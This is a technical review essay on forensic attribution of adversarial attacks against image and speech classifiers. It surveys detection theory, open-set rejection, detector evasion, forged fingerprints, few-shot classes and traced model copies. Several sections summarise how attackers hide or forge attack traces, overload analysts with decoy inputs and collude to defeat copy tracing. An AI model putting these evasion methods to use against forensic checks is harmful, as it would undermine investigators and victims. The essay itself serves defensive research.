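In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proves that detecting an attacked image is equivalent to classifying it correctly, apart from computing time and a factor of two in the size of the perturbation. This is the best-known theoretical result about the difficulty of detection. Researchers had widely assumed that detection was the easier task.

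In his definition, a detector is a classifier that can also reject an input. It is robust on a clean image x if it labels x correctly and, for every altered image within a distance ε of x, either gives the correct label or rejects it. Given such a detector, Tramèr builds a classifier that never rejects but is robust at distance ε/2:

1. Run the detector on the input. If it gives a label, use that label.
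2. If it rejects the input, search everything within ε/2 of the input for an image that the detector accepts, and use the label of that image.

Suppose an attacker moves x by at most ε/2. If the detector labels the perturbed image, the label is correct, because the image is within ε of x. If the detector rejects it, the search will find at least one accepted image, since x itself is accepted and close enough. Any accepted image the search finds is within ε/2 + ε/2 = ε of x, so its label is also correct.

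The classifier is impractical because it has to search too many images. With ε/2 equal to 4 brightness levels, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image has up to nine options, so the number of possible images has more than 2,900 digits. But the construction needs no training data beyond what the detector used. Tramèr argues that current robust classifiers seem to be limited by data rather than computing power, so even an impractical classifier with much higher robustness would be surprising.

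Tramèr uses this theorem to check published claims. One paper claimed that its CIFAR-10 detector had 75% robust accuracy against perturbations with an L2 size of up to 2.9. By the theorem, that implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at 1.45, but the best known classifier reached 30% at that size. Of 14 published detectors, 12 implied classifiers far better than any that existed. Tramèr's main explanation is that most of these papers tested a few fixed attacks and treated the results as covering every attack. Detectors with mathematical guarantees fit the theorem closely. One had a guaranteed accuracy of 37% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and the best guaranteed classifier reached 39% at half that distance.

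An open-set attribution system that labels each input as benign, a known attack or an unknown attack becomes a detector in Tramèr's sense when paired with an ordinary image classifier. The pair returns the classifier's label if the system answers "benign" and rejects the input otherwise. Suppose its developers claimed that, for 90% of CIFAR-10 images, the classifier labels the clean image correctly, the system accepts it as benign, and no successful attack within 8/255 can pass as benign. By the theorem, they would also be claiming a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255. When Tramèr wrote, the best robust accuracy at that distance was about 79% for classifiers trained without extra data.

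The theorem links the difficulty of two tasks without showing that either is impossible, so it does not rule out attribution. Tramèr notes that human vision is usually taken as evidence that robust classification is possible. The theorem also concerns the worst perturbation within the limit, whereas many investigations may involve standard attacks from public software libraries that were not designed to avoid detection. The proof does not cover patch attacks because the usual measure of a patch's size does not satisfy the triangle inequality, which the proof uses to show that two distances of ε/2 add up to at most ε.

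The definition also contains no attack classes, so a detector can satisfy it without distinguishing FGSM from CW. Even perfect accuracy at distinguishing them on known examples does not guarantee that a system satisfies the definition. The theorem therefore does not limit how accurately an analyst can name an attack once it is clear that one has occurred.

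## Attackers who hide or imitate a trace

An adaptive attacker knows, or guesses, how an attribution system works and shapes the perturbation to mislead it. There are three wrong answers such an attacker might want:

| What the attacker wants | What has to fail | Must the input also fool the target model? |
|---|---|---|
| An attack that looks benign | Detection | Yes |
| An attack that looks like a different, known attack | Naming the attack and, if the real one is unknown, rejecting it | Yes |
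| Ordinary inputs that look like an unknown attack | Rejection, and the analysts who study rejected inputs | No |

An attack that passes as benign never reaches attribution, and one that passes as a different attack misleads investigators and may implicate someone else. The easiest way to imitate a known attack is to use it, since public software libraries contain working copies. An attacker needs to forge the known attack's signature only when that attack would not work, for example because the target model can withstand it.

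An attacker can overload the analysts with ordinary inputs that look new. Suppose a laboratory's system rejects 100 inputs a day and its analysts can examine 150. If the attacker sends 1,000 altered but harmless photographs that the system also rejects, and the analysts pick at random, a real new attack has only a 14% chance of being examined that day. The laboratory could loosen its threshold to reject fewer inputs, but the system would then mistake more unknown attacks for known ones. This attacker also has an easier task than the other two, because the photographs don't have to fool any model.

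### Attacks on the rejection score

In *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks*, Enevoldsen, Gundersen and colleagues (2025) attacked the score that an object classifier uses to reject unfamiliar images. A false familiarity attack raises the score of an unknown object so that the classifier accepts it, while a false novelty attack lowers the score of a known object so that the classifier rejects it.

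They trained a network on 20 of the 200 kinds of object in Tiny ImageNet and treated the other 180 as unknown. The score was the maximum logit, which separated known from unknown images with an AUROC of 0.83 before any attack. In the informed setting, the attacker knows which images show known objects and alters only the known or only the unknown ones. The AUROC then fell far below the 0.5 of random scoring:

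| Informed attack | One step (FGSM) | Many steps |
|---|---|---|
| False novelty, on known objects | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| False familiarity, on unknown objects | 0.12 | 0.01 |

An AUROC of 0.01 means that the altered unknown images scored higher than the known ones in 99% of pairs. For false novelty, the comparison between the columns is uneven because the many-step attack had a larger size limit (0.07, against 0.04). If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a limit of 0.07 is about 18 brightness levels, more than twice the 8-level limit used in many experiments.

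In the uninformed setting, the attacker applies the same attack to every image. False familiarity lowered the AUROC only slightly in this setting, because the scores of known and unknown images rose together. Enevoldsen and colleagues therefore consider it less effective here than false novelty. But it could push the median score above the 99th percentile of the original scores. An analyst who had chosen a threshold in advance, even at that percentile, would then have accepted more than half of the altered images.

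The informed setting is closer to attack attribution because attackers normally alter only their own inputs, and they know whether those inputs are harmless or carry a perturbation from an algorithm they have just written. They may not know which attacks are on the analyst's list. The experiment also gave the attacker full access to the network, and the AUROC figures come from one dataset, one network design and one division into known and unknown classes.

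Shao, Perera and colleagues (2020) showed in *Open-set Adversarial Defense* that an attack can ruin rejection without targeting the rejection score. They trained a network with OpenMax on six of the ten classes in CIFAR-10 and attacked all the test images with FGSM, which targets the classification loss.

| | No attack | Attack, no defence | Attack, with their defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on known classes | 96.0% | 31.8% | 88.2% |
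| Open-set AUROC | 81.2 | 51.5 | 79.1 |

The AUROC is on a scale of 0 to 100, so 51.5 is close to chance. The perturbations were large, with a limit of 0.3, or about 76 brightness levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1. The defence was also weaker against PGD, with 74.2% accuracy and an AUROC of 70.6.

Both studies concern unknown kinds of object, so applying their results to attack attribution is an inference. It is a reasonable one, because an attribution network can use the same scores and an attacker can exploit its gradients in the same way. The defence would probably be harder to transfer, because Shao and colleagues train their network to remove adversarial noise from its internal features, and that noise is the evidence needed to attribute an attack.

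Attacks that make an unknown input look familiar also work outside images. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Threats to Automatic Modulation Open Set Recognition in Wireless Networks*, tested four systems that identify how a radio signal encodes its data. The systems knew eight types of signal and had to reject three others. They rejected only 23–34% of the unknown signals before any attack, and 0–14% after a many-step attack on each system. The attacks did not transfer reliably between systems. Those computed against OpenMax, one of the four, made another system reject 65–70% of the unknown signals, up from 33%. An attacker who guesses wrong about the analyst's method can therefore make an unknown signal easier to detect.

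### Detectors tested by attackers who know about them

Tests against unaware attackers overstate how secure a detector is. The classic evidence comes from Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, who tested ten detectors from seven papers against attackers with three levels of knowledge:

- An unaware attacker tries only to fool the classifier.
- A partly informed attacker knows the type of detector and how its designers trained it, but has to practise on a substitute.
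- A fully informed attacker has the detector itself.

The fully informed attacker defeated all ten detectors. Even against an attacker unaware of the detector, six did much worse than their designers had claimed, largely because the original tests had used weak attacks. One detector, which reads the classifier's internal activations, caught 99% of images from FGSM and another simple attack. Against CW, it caught 81% of attacked images and also flagged 28% of unattacked ones.

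Two of the failures are especially relevant to attribution. One detector flagged images whose internal features had a low density among the training examples. The density rules for rejecting unknown attacks work in much the same way. On CIFAR-10, 80% of the attacked images had a higher density score than the originals. Another detector worked on MNIST only because the digits have black borders, which attacks usually disturb. An attacker could probably avoid detection by leaving the borders alone. The same plain background probably helped Dotter and colleagues' classifier identify which attack was used on MNIST images.

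A failed adaptive attack doesn't prove that a detector is secure. Carlini and Wagner's first attempt against a detector based on randomized networks left 60% of the attacks detectable. After they reformulated the attacker's objective, 98% succeeded.

Later evaluations found much the same. *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks* (2020) describes how attackers can evade a detector that looks for a secret signature, even if they don't know the signature. The detector's designers then changed their scheme. In *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021), Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues reduced the accuracy of four newer defences to 0% without triggering their detectors. As a response, *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) proposes training the detector on attacks aimed at the detector itself. Perturbation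 Forgery held up well in an adaptive test, but its designers ran that test, and outsiders have often found stronger attacks than a defence's designers did.

### The cost of concealment

To look benign, a perturbation has to fool the model and leave the detector's score below its threshold, all within the same size limit. A linear example shows what the second requirement can cost. Suppose the model's output changes fastest in one direction and the detector's score changes fastest in another, with an angle θ between them. The smallest perturbation that fools the model without changing the detector's score is larger than the smallest one that only fools the model by a factor of

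1 / sin θ

At 90 degrees, an attacker can hide the trace without making the perturbation larger. At 45 degrees, hiding it requires a perturbation 41% larger, and at 30 degrees, one twice as large. If the perturbation cannot exceed a fixed limit, hiding the trace makes some attacks fail instead. At 45 degrees with a limit of 8 units, an attacker who hides the trace can fool the model only on images within 5.7 units of its decision boundary.

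Checking more features restricts the attacker further, but an image can be changed in many directions. If a signature of ten numbers depended on ten random directions in a 3,072-value image, an attacker who kept all ten unchanged would typically need a perturbation only about 0.2% larger. The real increase is probably greater, because training makes a signature sensitive to the directions that attacks use. Networks are also nonlinear, so only experiments can show how large the increase is.

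Carlini and Wagner measured the cost for detectors as the increase in the average L2 size of the perturbation when the attacker was fully informed:

| Detector | Dataset | Increase in size |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained to recognize attacked images | MNIST | 10–13% |
| Network trained to recognize attacked images | CIFAR-10 | under 5% |
| Network reading the classifier's internal activations | CIFAR-10 | 34% |
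| Density of internal features | MNIST | 86% |
| Agreement between randomized networks | MNIST | 80% |
| Agreement between randomized networks | CIFAR-10 | to about five times the size |

Another of the ten defences, blurring the image before classification, did not force attackers to use larger perturbations. The increases of 80% and 86% made the MNIST perturbations almost noticeable. On CIFAR-10, even the perturbations that were five times larger remained imperceptible because the originals were so small.

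A larger perturbation can make an attack easier to detect with a different test. In the energy test on residuals, for example, a perturbation five times larger makes the separation between benign and attacked images 25 times greater. A laboratory that combined several unrelated checks might therefore catch some of the attacks that one detector misses. An attacker who knew about all the checks could try to pass them all at once, though this would be harder.

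Not knowing the exact detector also makes the attack harder, but often not by much. Against a classifier with an extra class for attacked images, a partly informed attacker succeeded 98% of the time, with perturbations only 4% larger than the same method needed against an undefended classifier. Against the detector that uses internal activations, raising the success rate from 84% to 98% required perturbations 28% larger.

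### Forged and erased fingerprints

Nicholson and Emanuele acknowledge that they did not test adaptive attacks, or whether an attacker could modify an attack to make it harder to classify. Other research on attack attribution appears to have the same gap, apart from an adaptive test of a system called SimCat. Researchers therefore know little about how hard it is to hide from an attribution system, as opposed to a detector. Recent evidence on forged and erased traces comes mostly from neighbouring fields, especially research on tracing synthetic images to their generators.

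In *Smudged Fingerprints*, Yao and Juarez (2025) tested 14 such tracing methods on faces from 12 generators. A removal attack succeeds if the system names any wrong generator, and a forgery succeeds only if it names the one the attacker chose. Removal often worked more than 80% of the time when the attacker had full access to the tracing system, and more than 50% without it. Forgery was harder, and its success depended heavily on which generator the attacker wanted to imitate. The most accurate methods were often vulnerable, and none was both accurate and robust in every setting.

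Their review of earlier work describes an attack on co-occurrence tables that cut the accuracy of one detector of synthetic images from over 99% to nearly 0%. Goebel and colleagues use these tables to identify adversarial attacks, so their attribution method may be vulnerable too.

Removing an attack's trace should be harder than removing a generator's. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Deepfake detection methods vulnerable to attack*, JPEG compression, resizing or blurring is sometimes enough to obscure a generator's fingerprint. The fake face still serves its purpose afterwards. In an adversarial example, however, the trace is part of the perturbation that fools the model, so the same processing may disable the attack. The attacker has to change the trace and still fool the model, a requirement absent from the generator studies.

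Those studies do show that hiding a trace degrades the image. In *Not the Scalar, but Its Evolution* (2026), attackers who used only public material tried to hide which of two generators had made an image. When they could change each pixel by at most 1/255, the attribution method's AUROC stayed at 0.999. At 8/255, it fell to 0.952, and the images' structural similarity to the originals fell from 0.995 to 0.939, where 1 means identical. Average precision, which is more sensitive to false matches when true ones are rare, fell from nearly 1 to 0.78.

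Forgery can also take a lot of computation. *Lightweight Detection and Model Attribution of Synthetic Speech via Residual Statistical Fingerprints* (2024) reports three attacks meant to make synthetic speech look like the work of another known generator. The attackers knew every fingerprint in the system. Swapping one fingerprint for another succeeded 41% of the time on one collection of recordings and 70% on another. An optimization that took 1,000 steps per recording, compared with a single step for FGSM, raised these rates to 68% and 90%, and a second version of the optimization nearly always succeeded.

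A forged trace may leave evidence of the forgery. Every camera sensor has a fixed noise pattern, which a forger can estimate from someone's public photographs and add to an unrelated image. *Evaluating the Robustness of PRNU Source-Camera Attribution to the Fingerprint-Copy Attack* (2026) explains that a stronger copy matches the camera better but distorts the image more. An examiner who collects the same public photographs can also test whether the pattern was copied from them. Attack attribution has no obvious equivalent, because most perturbations change with every image and an attacker can run a known algorithm instead of copying its trace.

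Secrecy is a more promising idea to borrow. *SPRINT* (Yao and Juarez, 2025) chooses a secret set of pixels for each generator and trains a network to predict them from the whole image. The system attributes an image to the generator whose network makes the smallest error. An attacker who doesn't know the pixels has to develop attacks against a different prediction task, and attempts at removal and forgery succeeded about 1% of the time or less. Protection dropped sharply once a substantial part of the secret leaked, and the tests didn't let attackers submit trial images to the real system. A test with unfamiliar generators gave an AUROC of 99.3%, but it involved no active attacker.

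A forensic laboratory could meet these conditions more easily than a public website because it does not have to answer queries from strangers. Secret features have not been tested on adversarial perturbations, which are fainter than many generator traces and vary from image to image. They might therefore give a network that predicts a few secret pixels too little information to distinguish one attack from another.

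## What can be done and claimed after a rejection

An "unknown" result narrows the possibilities very little. The input may contain a new attack, a known attack aimed at an unfamiliar kind of model, or no attack at all.

One way to check for an attack is to record what happens inside the target model as it processes the input. *NeuroTrace* (2026) describes a detector that uses a graph of the model's activations and their dependencies across layers. Recording these slows the model down, so the paper recommends the method for offline work such as forensic analysis. The detector was tested on several kinds of attack, but it had been trained on all of them, and the paper warns against treating the results as evidence about an attacker who adapts to the detector.

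### Matching and grouping rejected inputs

The analyst can then look for other inputs that carry the same attack. A verification system computes the signatures of two inputs and reports a match if the signatures are similar enough. It doesn't need a class for the attack, so it can compare two rejected inputs.

In the Johns Hopkins speech research, verification had an equal error rate (EER) of 8.88% for known attacks and 36.53% for unknown ones. Estimating the perturbation before verification lowered these rates to 5.14% and 29.01%. The error fell by about two-fifths for known attacks but only about a fifth for unknown ones, perhaps because the signature network had learned the differences that distinguish known attacks from each other, not those that distinguish a new attack from them.

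The higher error rate applies to rejected inputs, and it is too high for building groups from single matches. Suppose an analyst compares one input carrying a new attack with 1,000 other rejected inputs, 100 of which carry the same attack. At an error rate of 29%, the system matches 71 of those 100 but also 261 of the other 900, so only 21% of the matches are correct.

Requiring several matches helps. If the analyst already has three inputs with the new attack and accepts only candidates that match all three, the group shrinks to about 36 correct inputs and 22 wrong ones, or 62% correct. This calculation assumes that errors in the three comparisons are independent, which is probably false, since a candidate with an odd background noise may resemble all three inputs for the same reason.

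### Learning a new class from a few examples

Once a group exists, the system has to learn the new class from the examples in it. In *Sample Efficient Detection and Classification of Adversarial Attacks via Self-Supervised Embeddings*, Moayeri and Feizi (2021) tested how few examples are enough. Their system, SimCat, passes each image through SimCLR, a network trained without labels to give similar outputs for altered versions of the same photograph. SimCLR turns the image into 2,048 numbers. SimCat trains only a linear classifier on those numbers and leaves SimCLR unchanged. The classifier computes a weighted sum of the numbers for each attack, using different weights for each, and picks the attack with the highest sum.

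A few examples can be enough because the classifier has few values to adjust. For eight attacks it has 8 × 2,049 = 16,392, compared with millions in a typical image network. Training also has a single best solution, which a standard algorithm finds quickly. A laboratory could add a class in minutes without retraining the encoder.

The main test used ImageNet photographs and eight attacks: PGD with two norms, L2 CW, two attacks that limit a perceptual distance, and attacks that shift pixels, change colours or alter JPEG data. The table gives average accuracy over ten trials. The middle column gives the accuracy of the same kind of classifier using features from a network trained with object labels.

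| Training images per attack | Naming the attack, SimCat | Naming the attack, label-trained features | Detecting an attack, SimCat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 27.1% | 19.4% | 68.5% |
| 10 | 32.8% | 22.6% | 71.5% |
| 25 | 40.7% | 28.9% | 74.3% |
| 50 | 48.9% | 36.1% | 76.5% |
| 100 | 58.1% | 42.8% | 79.2% |
| Guessing | 12.5% | 12.5% | 50% |

With 25 examples of each attack, SimCat identified attacks more than three times as accurately as guessing, but it was still wrong more than half the time. It did better on small photographs of house numbers, where it detected L-infinity PGD with 82.5% accuracy from five pairs of clean and attacked images. (The figure in the paper's abstract is above 85%.) SimCat also distinguished five types of data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts a model's training data, with 52.4% accuracy from ten examples of each.

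These examples were correctly labelled, but an analyst's group might not be. If a group of 25 images were 62% correct, the classifier would be trained on nine or ten wrong labels. SimCat's naming part also has no "unknown" answer, so it would need a separate rejection rule for the next new attack.

Moayeri and Feizi chose SimCLR because its output shifts more under attacks that people notice more easily. In an earlier experiment, participants saw clean and attacked images side by side for two seconds and judged whether they were the same. The share who saw a difference correlated strongly (0.854) with the distance between SimCLR's outputs for the two images. This correlation is a drawback for forensic work, because an attack that nobody notices will tend to shift the output only slightly. Most of the attacks in the main test used the largest of the experiment's three size limits, so fainter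 ones would probably need more examples.

The tests on unseen attacks support the same conclusion. Moayeri and Feizi trained the detector on seven attacks and tested it on the eighth. With 20 images per attack, accuracy averaged 71.1%, ranging from 80.1% on one of the perceptual attacks to 51.1% on CW, which is close to chance. With five images per attack, the average was 66.5%, but accuracy on CW was no worse. The variety of attacks mattered more than the number of images, since detectors trained on 100 images of a single attack averaged 64.7% on the others, slightly less than detectors trained on 35 images from seven attacks.

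The adaptive test also measured only detection, and Moayeri and Feizi did not report whether an attacker could make SimCat name the wrong attack. The attacker knew both the image classifier and the detector, and added a further L2 perturbation to images that were already adversarial. Detection accuracy fell from 73.2% to 39.3%. Training the detector on such images took about fifteen minutes and raised its accuracy under attack to 71.7%. The retrained detector was tested against the same kind of attack it had trained on, so a different one might still succeed.

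Later work has improved detection more clearly than learning from few examples. In their 2024 speech study, Joshi and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.982 for detecting attacks, which fell by at most 0.03 on unknown attacks. They also identified eight attack types with 86.48% accuracy and four source models with 72.28%. But they built a new dataset for this purpose, so the figures don't measure how well a system would learn a class from 25 recordings.

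After adding the class to a database, the laboratory should retest earlier rejections, since some may belong to the new class, and record which version of the database produced each answer. Retraining the signature network changes every signature it produces, so the laboratory needs to keep the original files to recompute the signatures. An attacker could also flood the system with harmless altered photographs until the laboratory adds a class for them. Real attacks that resemble those photographs would then be labeled harmless.

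### Inferring the attacker's aims and limits

An analyst can avoid a list of attack classes altogether by asking what kind of attacker would have made these changes. SHERLOC, the method of Choi and colleagues, searches for the attacker's knowledge of the model K, capability C and objective O that minimize

Σᵢ ‖αᵢ − α*(xᵢ; K, C, O)‖

Here xᵢ is a clean input, αᵢ is the perturbation the defender observed on it, and α* is the best perturbation for an attacker with those values. The search tries a hypothetical attacker, computes that attacker's best perturbation for every input, measures how far each is from the observed one, and adjusts the attacker.

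The method handles an unfamiliar attack algorithm the same way as a familiar one, but the defender needs the clean inputs and must know the general form of the attacker. In the linear case, for example, that form limits the attacker's changes to an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere that allows larger changes in some directions than in others. The method also assumes that the attacker chose nearly the best perturbation available.

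Choi and colleagues scored the recovered values on a scale where 1 means as good as knowing the truth and 0 means no better than the starting guess. These are results on synthetic data:

| | Linear model, 2 inputs | Linear model, 16 inputs | Quadratic model, 2 inputs | Quadratic model, 16 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1.00 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Objective | 1.00 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
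| Knowledge | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.02–0.34 | 0.64–0.72 |

The linear capability scores are optimistic because the method was given the lengths of the ellipsoid's axes and had to find only their directions. The table also shows the best of several configurations for each setting. On a real dataset of handwritten digits with 16 measurements each, the quadratic model scored 0.87–0.95 for the objective but only 0.19–0.49 for capability.

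Observing more attacks did not make it clear what the attacker knew. With 12 inputs, the knowledge score was 0.46–0.48 after 100 attacks and 0.49–0.50 after 5,000.

A defender may not need to know the attacker's true objective. On the digits, a defence built on the inferred objective achieved 72–105% of the gain from one built on the true objective. A control that received the same background information but no observed attacks achieved 15–20%, so most of the benefit came from observing the attacks. However, even perfect knowledge of the attacker's objective raised the model's average probability for the correct answer by only 0.02–0.03 in these tests.

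The reported tests of the method use at most 32 inputs, while even a small colour image has 3,072. An analyst also rarely has the clean version of an image. The method seems better suited to systems that log their own data, such as sensor networks, where the defender may be able to find the true values later.

### Giving each customer a different copy

A company that distributes a model can prepare for attribution before any attack by giving each customer a slightly different copy. An attack computed on one copy may carry a trace of it. The analyst then has to identify that copy, whose design the company knows, rather than the attack algorithm, which may be new.

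The idea arose partly by accident. *Sitatapatra* (2019) describes a defence that gives each model different secret settings so that attacks on one will not work on another. Its designers noticed that they could often trace an attacked image to the model used to make it, and compared this to "traitor tracing" in cryptography, which identifies the source of a leak. Large, coarse perturbations were easier to trace. *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks by Distributing Different Copies to Different Users* (2021) set out the scenario later work adopted, in which a seller gives each buyer a distinct copy of a model and a malicious buyer uses it to prepare attacks on the others.

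Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Tracing the Origin of Adversarial Attack for Forensic Investigation and Deterrence*, add a small network called a tracer to each copy. Copy i returns

Mᵢ(x) = C(x) + α · Tᵢ(x)

where C is the shared classifier, Tᵢ is the tracer and α is a small weight. Training makes the tracer's output change sharply in response to slight noise in the image. An attacker looking for the easiest way to change the label therefore tends to exploit the tracer more than the classifier. All the tracers are the same network with its outputs assigned to the labels in a different order.

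Suppose an attack turns a cat into a dog. The seller feeds the attacked image to every tracer and subtracts its score for "cat" from its score for "dog":

| | Score for dog | Score for cat | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy 1 | 0.8 | −0.6 | 1.4 |
| Copy 2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | −0.7 |
| Copy 3 | −0.2 | 0.1 | −0.3 |

Only copy 1's tracer pushes strongly towards the wrong label, so the attack probably came from copy 1. The seller doesn't need the clean image, because the two highest-scoring labels indicate the change.

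With five copies and α = 0.15, the method traced 90–98% of attacks correctly across three datasets and four attack algorithms, while guessing would be correct 20% of the time. The tracers reduced the model's ordinary accuracy by less than one percentage point. Fang and colleagues estimate a tracing accuracy above 96% for ten copies on CIFAR-10 with their better network. The basic scheme allows only 90 copies when there are ten labels, though they suggest a way to make more.

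The method's average accuracy is higher than its accuracy on attacks that work on another copy. This matters to investigators because a victim is most likely to report an attack that worked. In one test of 1,000 attacks, the method traced all 892 that failed on the other copies, but only 75% of the 108 that worked on another copy. With a different attack algorithm, 342 of 1,000 attacks worked on another copy, and the method traced 94% of those.

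*Identification of the Adversary from a Single Adversarial Example* (Cheng, Min and colleagues, 2023) uses a watermark instead. *Identification of Collusive Adversaries from a Single Adversarial Example*, a student project report by Hu, Cheng and Dou (2024), explains that each copy sets its own secret selection of pixels to zero before classifying an image. Those pixels can't affect that copy's answer, so someone attacking it has little reason to change them. The seller averages the absolute perturbation over each copy's secret pixels and suspects the copy with the lowest average.

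For example, the perturbation (3, 0, −4, 1) averages 0.5 over the second and fourth pixels, which copy A hides, and 1.5 over the first two, which copy B hides. The seller suspects copy A because its average is lower. This calculation needs the clean image, but Cheng and colleagues also propose a version that works without it.

Buyers can defeat both schemes by colluding, which *Adaptive Attractors* (2023) describes as combining information from several copies to weaken the differences between them. When Fang and colleagues computed attacks on two copies at once, tracing accuracy fell from 98% to 50%. In a test with two colluders and six copies, giving each copy a different main classifier as well as a different tracer restored accuracy to 97.5%.

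With the watermark, if two attackers average their images, the changes are small only at pixels hidden in both of their copies. Hu and colleagues choose the hidden pixels so that every possible group of colluders, up to a set size, leaves a different pattern. The seller, assuming the number of colluders is known, then compares the perturbation with the pattern for every group of that size. For three colluders among 100 customers, this takes 161,700 comparisons.

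The open-set problem remains even when the copies are distinct. Under the rules described here, the seller always attributes an attack to one of the copies, even if the attacker trained a separate model and never used any of them. The seller would have to add a threshold for deciding that an attack came from none of the copies.

### How much an alarm is worth

The chance that an alarm is correct depends on how common attacks are. At the 38% error rate from the speech tests, about 1 alarm in 62 is correct if 1 input in 100 carries a novel attack. If only 1 in 10,000 does, about 1 alarm in 6,100 is correct, because the attack has a 62% chance of raising an alarm while about 3,800 of the other 9,999 inputs raise false alarms.

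A likelihood ratio separates what the system contributes from what the analyst already knew. For one alarm, it divides the chance of an alarm on a novel attack by the chance of one on any other input:

0.62 / 0.38 = 1.63

The odds of a novel attack start at 1 to 9,999. Multiplying them by the likelihood ratio of 1.63 gives about 1 to 6,130. The alarm makes an attack about 63% more likely, but an attack is still very unlikely. With an error rate of 5%, the ratio would be 19, and about 1 alarm in 530 would be correct.

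A laboratory can estimate the likelihood ratio from tests, but the starting odds depend on the case. These odds are much higher for a photograph taken from a suspect's attack folder than for one from a public website. A report that gives only "94% probability of PGD" combines the likelihood ratio and the starting odds into one number, and a softmax probability is not a measure of either.

For a novel attack, even the ratio is uncertain, because nobody has measured how often the system detects that attack. The best substitute is to measure detection on attacks left out of training. In the 2024 speech tests, the error rates on left-out attacks correspond to ratios from about 6 for CW to about 21 for FGSM, so it would be more honest to report a range.

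Several inputs can give stronger evidence than one. Suppose 1 account in 10,000 sends only images with a novel attack, and the rest send only benign ones. An investigator tests 100 images from one account, and 62 raise an alarm. Each alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by 1.63, and each of the 38 images without an alarm multiplies them by 0.61. Together they multiply the odds by about 127,000, which raises the probability of an attack from 0.01% to 93%.

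Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the errors are independent. Suppose 1 benign account in 200 uses an unusual camera that triggers the alarm on 62% of its photographs. The evidence is then as likely from one of those accounts as from an attacker, so the combined ratio can't exceed 200, and the probability of an attack is at most about 2%. Testing more photographs from the account would not help, so the investigator would need different evidence, such as benign photographs from the same camera.

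### From a tool to a person

When an attack matches a public library, the relevant ratio compares how often the suspect would use that library with how often other possible attackers would.

Suppose 50 people are equally likely at first to have carried out an attack, and the analyst is certain that the attacker used a particular library. If the suspect uses it in 80% of attacks and the others use it in 40%, the likelihood ratio is 2, and the probability that the suspect did it rises from 2% to about 4%. Better attribution can't raise this probability further, since the analyst is already certain about the library.

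A rare detail can be much stronger evidence. If the attack has an unusual step size that the suspect uses 80% of the time and the others use 1% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 80 and the probability that the suspect made the attack rises to 62%. But the 1% is hard to estimate without a large collection of attacks, and it stops being valid once the step size becomes public, because someone else can copy it to implicate the suspect.

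A traced model copy gives a stronger lead because it belongs to one customer. But that customer may be a company with hundreds of employees, or the victim of a stolen password. Cheng and colleagues therefore describe their target as the first compromised copy. To identify a person, an investigator also needs records of who could query that copy and when.
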